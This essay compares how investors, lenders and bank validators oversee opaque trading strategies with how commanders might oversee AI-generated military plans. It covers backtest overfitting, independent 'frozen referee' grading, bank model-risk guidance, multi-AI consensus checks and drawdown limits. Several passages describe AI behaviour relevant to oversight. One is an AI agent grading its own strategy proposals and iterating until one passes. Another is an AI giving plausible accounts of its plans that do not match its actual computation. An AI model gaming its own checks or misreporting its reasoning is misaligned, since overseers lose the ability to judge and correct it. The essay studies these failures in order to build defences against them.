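# Deciding when to stop a strategy you cannot follow: what the oversight of black-box trading offers to war

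## Who oversees strategies they cannot follow, in markets and in war

An opaque strategy is a trading strategy or military plan whose reasoning the people responsible for it cannot follow. Such strategies are common in finance. Pension funds invest in hedge funds that keep their methods secret, banks lend to those funds, and risk managers approve computer models that they could not have written. All of them are overseers, who have the authority to limit or stop a strategy but do not run it. Overseers are responsible for the result and must decide each day whether to let the strategy continue, even though they cannot judge its reasoning.

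As artificial intelligence begins to draft campaign plans, some military writers expect commanders to oversee strategies they cannot follow, as some investors and lenders already do. Investors and lenders have had decades to work out rules for stopping such strategies, and some of those rules have failed, with large losses. Whether any of the rules would help a commander depends on why the strategy is hard to follow and on what the overseer can see and do about it.

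### Secrecy, complexity and machine learning

A strategy may be opaque simply because its owners keep it secret. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades on statistical models, manages money for outside clients without showing them the models. In 2020 its main stock fund for outsiders lost roughly a fifth of its value, while the private fund it runs mostly for its staff made a very large gain. The clients had to decide whether to stay without seeing the models, and many withdrew their money.

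People can misjudge how a complex set of trades will behave even when they can see every position. In 2012 a London office of the bank JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. Its traders had built up bets in opposite directions and expected them largely to offset one another, but they did not.

Machine learning poses a different problem. A programmer who writes a trading rule has a reason for it, but a model that learns from data is a large set of numerical weights, and nobody has written down a reason for them. Engineers at Man Group, a London investment manager, built such a system in the 2010s. It made money in tests, but they could not explain its trades. The firm at first kept it away from clients' money and later let it trade small sums. Some managers still do not let such systems make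 the final decision. In WTOP's *AI Stock Trading* (2026), Matthew Lyberg, global head of AI at Manulife Wealth & Asset Management, describes AI as an accelerator and not an autonomous decision-maker.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A secretive fund could open its books, and a large client can sometimes insist on it. More time, more staff and simpler positions all help with complexity. None of this helps much with a learned model, because its owner cannot give the reasons for its decisions. The overseer can then judge the strategy only by what it does and what results.

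### What each overseer sees and can stop

The overseers of a hedge fund do not all have the same information, and the one with the most information does not always have the power to act.

| Overseer | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Monthly or quarterly returns, the manager's letters, yearly audited accounts; seldom the positions | Their own stake, by withdrawing on fixed dates after weeks or months of notice |
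| Risk manager inside the firm | Every position, usually daily or faster | Any trade, provided that the firm's heads back the order |
| Lender, usually a bank | The positions it finances, but not those that rival banks finance | New borrowing, at short notice; existing positions, by demanding more collateral and selling what it holds if the fund cannot pay |
| Regulator | Periodic filings, and whatever an examination turns up | Trading in a security, or a firm that breaks the rules; not a lawful strategy that is merely losing money |

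Investors bear the losses but see the least of the strategy. They may also be unable to withdraw their money when they want to, because many funds reserve the right to cap withdrawals. The risk manager sees the most but works for people whose pay depends on the strategy. A lender's power takes effect fastest. A margin call, which is a demand for more collateral after losses, can put a fund out of business within days, though the lender makes it to protect its own money and not the investors'.

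All of them rely on the same few numbers, which a small example can show. Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund. Its return, the percentage gain or loss on their money, is 22% in the first year, −2% in the second, 22% in the third and −2% in the fourth, an average of 10%. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how far they typically stray from their average. Here every year lies exactly 12 percentage points from the average, so the volatility is 12%. The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate, divided by yearly volatility. If government bills paid 4% a year over the period, the fund's Sharpe ratio is

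(10% − 4%) / 12% = 0.5

A fund with the same average return and half the volatility would score 1.0, having earned as much with smaller swings.

After four years the investors' money has grown to about $143 million. In the fifth year it rises to $150 million and then falls to $120 million. A fall from the highest point so far is called a drawdown. This one is 20%, and the fund now needs a gain of 25% to get back to its peak. Someone who invested at the start still has a profit, but someone who invested at the peak has lost a fifth of their money.

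Borrowing enlarges a fund's gains and losses relative to its capital. Leverage is the total value of the fund's positions divided by its own capital. If the fund borrows $240 million to hold $360 million of positions on its remaining $120 million, its leverage is three. A 1% fall in the positions then costs 3% of the capital, and a fall of one third wipes the capital out. The $360 million figure comes from marking to market, which means valuing each position at the price it would fetch today. A bond that cost $10 million and would now sell for $8 million counts as a $2 million loss, even though the fund has not sold it. When a position rarely trades, somebody has to estimate that price, and any error carries into all the other figures.

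### False stops and late stops

A 20% drawdown is bad for this fund, but plausible for a strategy that normally swings by 12 points a year. The record might also look like this if the strategy had stopped working. *Inside the Black Box* (Reale, 2026) describes the investor's difficulty as telling a real edge from a lucky streak, and the same doubt applies to losses.

An investor can make a false stop, leaving a strategy that is still sound and giving up the later gains, or a late stop, leaving a failed strategy only after it has done avoidable damage. Every stopping rule trades these errors against each other. Suppose the investor plans to leave at a drawdown of 20%. Lowering that limit to 10% would end failed strategies with more money left, but it would also end more sound ones during ordinary bad spells. Raising it to 30% would do the reverse. The investor needs better information to reduce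 both errors at once, because moving the limit cannot do so.

A false stop is harder to detect afterwards than a late one, which leaves a measurable loss. An investor can often detect a false stop by looking up how the fund did after they left, but a commander who calls off an offensive never learns how it would have ended. Pfaff (2026) adds in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations. Even the full outcome of a campaign therefore does not settle whether the plan was sound, and a commander may never find out which mistake, if either, they made.

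### The argument that military plans will be opaque

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that commanders should expect plans they cannot understand. Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at Army Cyber Command. They consider commanders who carry out a machine's strategies, the reverse of the familiar worry about autonomous weapons that carry out human orders.

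They start from the premise that advanced AI will have what they call strategic acuity, meaning that its judgments will far surpass human ones in certain complex domains. They give two reasons. First, deep learning finds faint patterns in more wargames, sensor feeds and historical cases than any staff could read. Second, a system can improve by playing against itself, without being limited by human examples, as AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within hours.

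Games, however, have fixed rules and an agreed score, and a machine can replay them millions of times. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) admires the same systems but also describes how brittle they could be. OpenAI Five, a team of AI players for the computer game Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, yet its makers had to rework the model whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps. Today's general models cope far better with unfamiliar problems than that narrow system of the 2010s did, so brittleness is now a weaker objection. The lack of a trustworthy simulator for war is a stronger objection, because improving a model does not by itself give it the practice that replaying a game provides.

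Hill and Blair next claim that the more creative and less obvious a machine's judgment is, the less a human commander will comprehend it at first sight. Their main example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Masters thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Scharre reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A few famous moves do not establish a general law, and some machine play becomes less strange with time, as when chess grandmasters explored new openings because of AlphaZero. But Hill and Blair are writing about *immediate* comprehensibility, and a commander with hours to decide cannot wait a year for an idea to become clear.

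The last premise is that an AI system can produce an account of its plan that sounds sensible but has little to do with the computation behind it. A commander under pressure would struggle to tell an accurate account from an invented one. Hill and Blair do not think that training officers to be more sceptical solves the problem, because scepticism takes time. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed their decisions while they questioned the system's logic. This premise matters most to anyone deciding whether to stop a plan, because if it holds, asking the system why the plan is going badly will not help much.

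Hill and Blair conclude from these premises that a commander must either act on an AI's recommendation without understanding it or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who trusts its own AI. Investors have an easier choice, since someone who distrusts every opaque fund can keep the money in government bills. Hill and Blair's remedy is to compare the outputs of several independently built AIs before anyone acts on the plan. They do not discuss when a commander should abandon a plan already under way.

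Hill had been working on the problem for some years. In April 2019 he helped to lead a conference at the War College on how AI could change command, which Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* describes. One expert told the officers that a well-made program could print a proof that its solution was the best available, assuming the information it had received was correct, but that the proof would be a search tree too big for any human to look through. This kind of opacity comes from complexity and can arise without machine learning. Another participant asked when one gives up trying to understand and just hits the "I-believe button".

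The conference also took up unity of command, the principle that a single commander should direct all the forces in an operation. If an officer approves a machine's plan without being able to understand it, command might rest with the officer, the machine, whoever set the machine's goals, or its programmers. The participants reached no final answer. Breaking Defense's example of a successful alien method is Amazon's practice of shelving goods wherever there is space, which saves time and money but which no human mind could keep track of. Amazon's managers need not follow the logic of the shelves because they can measure the minutes and dollars. A general has no comparable figure for a campaign, so the example is less reassuring than it looks.

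Other military writers dispute the forecast. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, doubt that language models are fit for planning at the higher levels of war, and reject the idea that commanders should become the models' agents. They describe a War College wargame of July 2025 in which, early in the game, one team asked Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for a plan. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The team discovered the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game as a result.

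Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the game is weak evidence of what current models can plan. It is better evidence about overseers. Seeing that the plan lacked resources took no superhuman insight, yet the team was slow to drop it. Deference can delay a stop even when the people in charge understand what has gone wrong. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) reach the opposite conclusion to Hill and Blair about where trust should come from.

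### What AI does in military planning in late 2026

AI already plays a large part in choosing what to strike. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Maven combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer within it. But Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official quoted in O'Connor's (2026) *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, points out that these systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success.

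Planning itself is moving in the same direction. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a group of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The US Air Force uses AI tools to explore courses of action for its own side, and Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that it plans to use them for the simulated enemy too. Stanley also mentions Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment for developing novel tactics. Of these examples, it is the closest to the unconstrained exploration that Hill and Blair have in mind.

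*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system took less than a minute to produce courses of action that evaluators rated 97% viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. The vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, the trial lasted two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. A plan counted as viable if it could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Evaluators could check this, so the plans were not opaque in Hill and Blair's sense. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) similarly argues, more generally, that AI can support and even emulate elements of operational planning, but that staffs should not rely on it uncritically.

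No public report up to early December 2026 describes a force carrying out a campaign plan that its own commanders could not follow, but secrecy limits what can be inferred from this. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy has classified annexes. He also argues that military users of AI face much less outside correction than civilian users do. A judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations, and job applicants can sue over a discriminatory hiring tool. In war, the facts are often uncertain, classification keeps evaluators from seeing the data, and taxpayers and civilians bear much of the harm from errors.

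A commander resembles a hedge fund's risk manager, but with unusually strong power to halt a strategy. A government resembles an investor in the fund, who depends on reports from the people running the strategy. Neither has a close equivalent of a fund's lender, an outsider with its own money at risk who can cut off a failing strategy in days.

Writers have compared markets with war for at least a decade, mostly on the subject of speed. Defense One (2015) published an argument for keeping a human in the loop as a circuit breaker, like the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, published a warning that battlefields lack such fail-safes. Paul Scharre, whose work on games appears above, has since discussed the danger of a "flash war" with 80,000 Hours. *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton (Center for Ethics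 and the Rule of Law), starts from the 2010 flash crash and proposes automatic limits on military AI when a conflict escalates too quickly.

Limits of that kind respond to sudden movement. They would not stop a fund that loses 2% a month for a year, or an offensive that slowly uses up an army while each week's report remains tolerable. This literature offers much less guidance on how long to continue with a single opaque plan as its results worsen, a decision that investors and lenders routinely face.

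## What overseers check before a strategy starts

An overseer has the most freedom before a strategy starts, because refusing it then gives up only the gains it might have made. But nobody has yet seen the strategy work. Investment firms make up for this with simulations on past data, review by people who did not design the strategy, and trials that risk little money. An army can copy the independent review fairly easily, but it has much more trouble finding comparable data.

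### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

A backtest simulates a strategy on past data. It suits opaque strategies because an overseer can read the results without knowing why the strategy made any trade. But researchers usually test many combinations of holding periods, thresholds and markets, then show the overseer only the one that did best. Part of its success comes from fitting accidents in the data that will not recur, which statisticians call overfitting.

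The size of the effect depends on how many variants the researcher tried. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated it for variants with no skill at all. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio that a one-year backtest shows is a random number, roughly normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of N independent numbers of this kind will on average be about

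E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve, γ is a constant of about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For ten worthless variants the formula gives 1.57, more than three times the Sharpe ratio of the example fund in the previous section, entirely from picking the luckiest one. More data lowers this figure, which is divided by the square root of the number of years. Even with five years of data, a researcher who tries 45 worthless variants should expect the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.

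Bailey and his co-authors also demonstrated the mistake using 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, about four years' worth. They searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the entry day, holding period, stop-loss level and direction of the bet. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that did not account for the search put the chance that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1%, although the prices contained no pattern.

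Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the same reasoning into a correction. Their test compares a strategy with the best result that luck would have produced over the whole search, instead of comparing it with zero:

DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, for example per day, and T is the number of periods. The benchmark SR₀ is the expected maximum from the first formula, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the variants. s and k are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, which measure how lopsided the returns are and how often extreme values occur. These terms lower the score of a strategy that usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. Z converts the result into a probability that the true Sharpe ratio exceeds the benchmark.

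The Sharpe ratio of 1.27 in the random-price example matches what the first formula gives for the best of about 100 independent worthless rules over four years. The 8,800 rules overlapped heavily, so they may have amounted to no more than about 100 independent tries. With 1.27 as the benchmark, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 50%, which is no evidence of skill.

Many investors use a cruder correction, halving any Sharpe ratio that comes from a backtest. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, think this penalizes the best strategies too much and marginal ones too little. In one of their examples, a strategy shows a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years. It would have less than a 0.1% chance of doing so well by luck if it were the only strategy tested, but that chance rises to about 15% if it is the best of 200, and its corrected ratio is then 0.32.

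All these corrections depend on the number of variants tried, which researchers rarely report. An overseer cannot work it out from the finished strategy, and an AI agent may try thousands of variants overnight. The firm therefore has to record every trial as it happens, in a log the designer cannot edit.

A common alternative is to hold back part of the data and test the finished strategy on it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, give several reasons to distrust this test. The researcher usually knows how markets behaved in the years they held back, and can return to those years after each failure until something passes. A language model may also have been trained on accounts of those years. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, cite evidence that such models reproduce financial facts from their training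 period in ways that look like forecasts. Similarly, nobody learns much by asking a language model to replan a famous military campaign, because its training data includes how the campaign ended.

### Wargames can mislead in the same way

The nearest military equivalent of a backtest is a run through a wargame or a computer simulation. An AI planner can generate a thousand plans, simulate them all and present the one that scores best. That score will be too high, for the reason just described. Suppose each plan has a true 50% chance of success, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best plan will appear to have about an 82% chance. A commander who sees only that plan and its score cannot tell that the estimate is inflated.

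Extra runs of the simulator help less than extra years of market data do, because they average out the simulator's randomness but not the mistakes in its rules. If the simulator understates how much fuel an advance consumes, it does so in every run, and a search for high scores will tend to favor plans that depend on the error.

A program called Eurisko showed early on how far such a search can go. In 1981 its creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-combat wargame. Experienced players thought the fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships was absurd, but it won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. Its fleets were excellent under the game's rules, but nobody can say whether they would be good in a real space war, because there has never been one. Simulations of a war between major powers have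 a milder form of the same problem.

Bailey and his co-authors define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the strategy variant with the best results on one part of the data ranks in the bottom half on the rest. To estimate it, they cut the history into blocks, pick the winner on half of them, check its rank on the other half, and repeat this for every way of dividing the blocks in half. An army could adapt this test by replacing the blocks with simulators built by separate teams. The planner would search for plans on some of the simulators, and reviewers would rank those plans on the others. If the winning plans regularly dropped into the bottom half, the reviewers could conclude that the planner was exploiting the simulators it had searched on, without understanding any of the plans. They would still miss any mistake common to all the simulators, such as the assumption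 that the enemy will give up after losing its capital.

### Separating the proposer from the judge

An AI agent that designs strategies creates a further problem if it also grades them, because it can read each verdict, adjust its next proposal and continue until something passes. By mid-2026, about 25 systems that use agents to design strategies had appeared in trading research. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that the agent did both jobs in every one they examined. They built an alternative in which the agent only proposes strategies, and a "frozen referee", a fixed statistical procedure that the agent cannot alter, decides which ones enter the portfolio.

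The proposals are investment factors. A factor ranks stocks by some characteristic, buys the top fifth and bets against the bottom fifth. Its daily score X is the correlation between yesterday's ranking and today's returns. A good factor averages only 0.02 or 0.03 a day, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so chance dominates any short record. The referee ignores everything that happened before the agent submitted the factor. It then opens an imaginary account of 1 for the factor and each day stakes a fraction λ of the account on a positive score:

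account today = account yesterday × (1 + λ × X)

The referee sets λ before it sees X. For a factor with no edge, the account has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. That limit holds however often anyone looks, so an agent gains nothing by waiting for a lucky day. Because many factors are in play, the referee sets a far higher bar. In the experiments, which allowed for 2,000 candidates, the first factor had to reach 40,000, the second 20,000, and so on down. A resubmitted copy starts again from 1 and uses up another of the 2,000 places. (A similar bet, run in reverse, later retires factors that have stopped working.)

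Qu and colleagues tested the referee on about ten years of data for the CSI 500, an index of Chinese stocks. They compared it with three "leaky" referees that copied common shortcuts. One ran a standard significance test every day and admitted a factor the first time it passed, another lowered its threshold as a factor aged, and the last admitted every factor after 126 trading days. The table gives the average number of false admissions per run of seven to ten years. A false admission is an admitted factor whose realised edge fell short of a minimum set in advance.

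| Referee | A simple script proposes | A language model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Daily significance test | 86.2 | 37.4 |
| Falling bar | 105.2 | 43.5 |
| No test | 196.0 | 78.0 |

The language model made fewer bad proposals than the script when the referee was leaky, but its intelligence did not make up for a poor referee. The frozen referee's advantage depends on the definition of a false admission. When Qu and colleagues measured each type of factor against its own trading costs, the leaky referees admitted only two to three times as many bad factors as the frozen one.

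The researchers also simulated a simpler honest judge, a trading desk that tested each factor once, 500 trading days after submission, and corrected for the number of tests. It did well in some settings. With four types of factor, it made 16.4 false admissions, compared with 11.7 for the frozen referee. With nine types, many of them with small positive edges, it made 41.4, compared with 9.8.

The referee's strictness delays admission and reduces returns. A sound factor typically waited about 500 trading days, or two years, for admission, and a factor at the minimum edge would need more than five years. The portfolio of admitted factors had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 to 0.50 after costs, while a portfolio that admitted everything reached 0.59 to 0.77. Part of the gap arose because the strict portfolio was empty while the other was already invested. The rest arose because the referee scored one-day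 predictions and so rejected momentum, a type of factor that was profitable only when held for a month or more. The patient desk waited just as long but admitted a better mix, and its portfolio reached 0.59 to 0.65. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the choice of score, and an army that grades plans on what it can count daily should expect a similar distortion.

Military planners can adopt this division of labour with little difficulty. The office that builds or runs a planning system should not choose the simulator that tests it, set the standard for success or report the score. The reviewers should set that standard before they see the plan. The statistical guarantee does not carry over to war, because it needs hundreds of daily results from one unchanged strategy and assumes that nothing the proposer does affects those results. In war, an enemy who sees a plan unfolding will react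 and change later results.

An army can build a track record for its planning system rather than for any one plan. Before each exercise or operation, the system would forecast how much fuel the force will use, how long a bridge will take to build and where the enemy will move, and a separate office would score the forecasts. A good record would make the system's forecasts more credible, though less so for a plan without precedent. The record would also go out of date quickly, because AI companies now replace their leading models within months and each new model needs its own record.

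### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long had departments that act as the separate judge. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is faulty or misused. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, banks responded by spending heavily on regular validation, documentation and dedicated departments, and some applied the guidance more rigidly than regulators had intended.

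The guidance centred on "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who can force a change. US regulators kept that idea when they replaced the document on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the challengers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to have them fixed. Validators examine a model's design, compare its outputs with what later happened and monitor it in use. Where they cannot usefully assess the theory behind a model, they may compare it with other models. They normally finish before the bank first uses the model. If the bank cannot wait, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until they finish.

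The new version is less demanding of banks than the old one. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes that the 2011 text had no size threshold, whereas the revision is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The revision also states that regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out their own controls for these systems. The guidance still covers other kinds of machine learning, such as a model that forecasts bond prices. It does not cover an AI agent that invents bond strategies, although the agent's reasoning may be harder to check than the model's.

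In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) make a case for treating such agents separately. They argue that a single validation cannot cover a system whose behaviour varies with its inputs and its dealings with other agents, and that periodic reviews come too late. They propose software monitors beside each model, with further layers at the firm, the regulator and an independent auditor. Their argument is for different rules, which the April guidance did not supply.

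Regulators have begun to fill the gap. In a bulletin on the guidance, the OCC (2026) announced a coming request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A separate OCC framework (2026) sets out how bank examiners should assess what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including in market activities, and covers permitted uses, risk tiers, testing and independent challenge. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Banking does not yet have a settled procedure for validating AI agents that an army could borrow.

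Even the older procedure fits only some military uses. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff contrasts a system that identifies enemy vehicles with one that writes plans. Analysts can check the first against real vehicles and retrain it when it errs. A plan depends on future events and an enemy's intentions, so a validator may have no correct answer to compare it with. Pfaff recommends that commanders assess whether the staff and the machine together detect changes and adapt to them, and that they repeat the assessment in every planning cycle.

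Validation is still useful despite that advice, because experts can check many of a plan's claims before it starts, such as the load a bridge will bear or the number of shells in a depot. They can reject an impossible plan without understanding why the machine recommended it. In the War College wargame of July 2025, one team nearly lost because of a lack of resources, which an ordinary logistics check should have caught. The banks' emphasis on standing applies here too, since a logistics officer who finds the shortage needs the authority to hold up the order, not just comment on it.

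Validation can also do harm if people take it as permission to stop watching. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users lose the habit of checking.

### Hill and Blair's two gates

Hill and Blair want a check that works at machine speed and does not depend on explanations. They model it on field artillery, where a crew fires only when separately calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. In their scheme, several independently built AIs analyse the same military problem, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. At the first gate, "calibration by consensus", a recommendation gains trust if the systems agree on it. At the second, "calibration by disagreement", people scrutinise any conflict between the answers, because it may reveal a bias or bad data. Commanders would then spend their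 limited time on the disputed cases.

The systems' agreement is weaker evidence that a plan is sound if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three AIs endorses 10% of the fatally flawed plans it reviews. If their errors are independent, all three endorse one such plan in 1,000. If half of each system's errors come from a common source, such as the same false report about enemy reserves, all three endorse about one in 20, which is 50 times as many.

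Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, partly because different people made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

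Language models share much more than a specification, because their makers train them on much of the same public text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared how more than 350 models answered standard test questions. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Multiple-choice questions are very different from campaign plans, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that agreement between models will become more trustworthy as they improve.

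The Federal Reserve shares this concern, and in its guidance it tells banks to consider risk across all their models together, including the risk from common data, assumptions or methods. Kurshan and colleagues add that financial firms depend heavily on a few outside suppliers for their AI. A defence ministry that licenses its planning systems from three companies could have the same weakness, especially if all three systems use the same intelligence feed.

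The comparison with artillery is also loose. Firing solutions are sets of numbers, so a rule can specify how close two of them must be. But two campaign plans might attack the same port for different reasons, or pursue the same idea a week apart, and somebody has to decide whether they agree. Firing calculations also rest on well-tested physics, so a match between them usually means they are right.

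A more awkward problem is that the second gate may block the plans Hill and Blair most want to use, those that no human would have thought of. If only one of five systems finds such a plan, the others will disagree with it, and the gate will pass it to people who, on Hill and Blair's own account, cannot judge it in time. A strict consensus rule would filter out many of the original plans, but loosening it would let more bad plans through.

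Disagreement is therefore a more useful signal than agreement. When two systems make incompatible predictions about the same event, at least one of them is wrong, whatever they have in common. An army could learn more from agreement if it first measured how often its systems fail together on problems with known answers, and counted closely related systems as one vote. It could also give some systems different intelligence sources, or have them try to defeat the plan instead of approving it.

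### Starting with a small stake

A firm that has finished its checks still does not know whether the strategy works, so it usually limits how much it can lose. It may first run the strategy on paper, recording each trade before the outcome is known, and then trade a little real money. Zhu and Cai explain that a paper portfolio prevents the designer from choosing with hindsight but does not show what prices real orders would get. They add that a live account shows those prices, but only for the amount traded and the period covered. Their review of public research up to August 2026 found no general AI method shown to earn lasting excess returns after costs, so the use of AI is no reason to skip a step.

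Suppose a firm with $1 billion gives a new strategy $10 million and sets a drawdown limit of 10%. If the firm can get out at the limit, the strategy can lose at most $1 million, or a thousandth of the firm's capital. If live returns and trading costs stay within the range the firm expected, it might raise the stake to $30 million and later to $100 million. At $100 million the planned maximum loss is $10 million, but by then the firm has watched the strategy trade for longer. Prices can jump past the limit before the firm can sell, so it also needs to restrict borrowing and use automatic order controls to cap the size of any single trade.

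A short trial, even a year of live trading, does little to distinguish a good strategy from a worthless one. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, has about a 16% chance of earning less than government bills in its first year, while a worthless strategy has about a 50% chance of beating them. The trial is better at exposing practical faults, such as software errors or shares that the firm cannot borrow, which often appear within weeks. It also has to produce real results from an independent source, which the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff never had.

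A strategy that works with a small stake may stop working when the stake grows. A fund that trades $10 million can buy without moving the price, while one that trades $1 billion pushes prices against itself and attracts imitators. In war the enemy reacts deliberately, so a new drone tactic may work on ten targets before the enemy notices it and then fail on the next hundred.

Some military plans can nevertheless begin small. An air force can strike a few supply depots and see whether deliveries to the front fall before it commits more aircraft. Hill and Blair again use artillery as an example of learning from error. The first rounds usually miss, an observer reports by how much, and the crew corrects its aim before firing the full barrage. They apply the idea to disagreements between AIs, but it fits a staged commitment even better, because the trial takes few rounds, shows its result within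 minutes, and tests what the full barrage will do.

The trial rounds also warn the target. At Cambrai in November 1917, British gunners aimed by calculation and fired no ranging shots beforehand, because surprise mattered more to the attack than the extra accuracy. A plan that depends on surprise loses value each time the enemy sees it rehearsed. Other plans cannot be tested in part. An encirclement needs both arms, so a force that sends only one is testing a different and probably worse plan.

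Grant's Vicksburg campaign, with which Hill and Blair open their article, contained both kinds of commitment. During the winter of 1862–63 his army tried to get around the city's defences with canals and expeditions through the bayous, and he dropped each attempt when it failed. His final plan required the army to cross the Mississippi below the city. In April 1863 Admiral David Porter's gunboats ran past the Vicksburg batteries at night to make the crossing possible. Their passage tested one part of the plan by showing that ships could survive the guns. But the test was also a commitment, because Porter had warned Grant that the gunboats would not be able to get back up against the current. After the army crossed on 30 April and moved inland, Grant could no longer have withdrawn it easily.

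An overseer can look for such points without understanding why a plan should work. The staff or the planning system can mark the last moment at which the force could still withdraw, estimate what it would lose by withdrawing later, and list what the commander should have seen by then. A reserve that the plan may not use without new approval limits the possible loss, much as a firm's cap on a single strategy does, although how much of the committed force survives also depends on the enemy.

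If a plan allows no useful trial before that point, the commander has to rely on the planner's record. Hill and Blair note that Sherman thought Grant's plan reckless but went along with it because he knew and trusted Grant. An AI planner would have to build a comparable record in smaller operations, which would be the least like the campaign where the commander needs to rely on that record.

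## Telling an ordinary losing run from a failed strategy

Even sound strategies have losing runs, so a loss alone does not show that anything is wrong. Many firms therefore set a drawdown limit, a fall from the peak at which they scale back or end the strategy. Such a limit is in effect a statistical test. An overseer who knows how much a sound strategy's profits should vary can estimate how many sound and failed strategies the limit will stop.

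### How far a sound strategy can fall

The simplest useful model comes from three researchers at Capital Fund Management, a Paris investment firm. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, treat a strategy's cumulative profit as Brownian motion with drift, a continuous random walk with a steady upward pull:

change in profit = μ × time step + σ × random shock

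Here μ is the average yearly profit and σ the yearly volatility. If profit is counted in units of volatility, σ equals 1 and μ equals the Sharpe ratio (SR), so that one number determines how deep and how long drawdowns tend to be. For a strategy with a ten-year record, Rej and colleagues calculated the drawdown that a sound strategy has only a 5% chance of exceeding at the end of the record. Their results lie close to two simple curves:

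depth = 1.50 / SR

length = 2.14 / SR²

Depth is measured in yearly volatilities and length in years since the last peak. In a long record, the chance that a strategy stands at least d below its peak on a given day is e^(−2 × SR × d). Setting this to 5% gives the depth formula, d = ln(20) / (2 × SR), or about 1.50 / SR.

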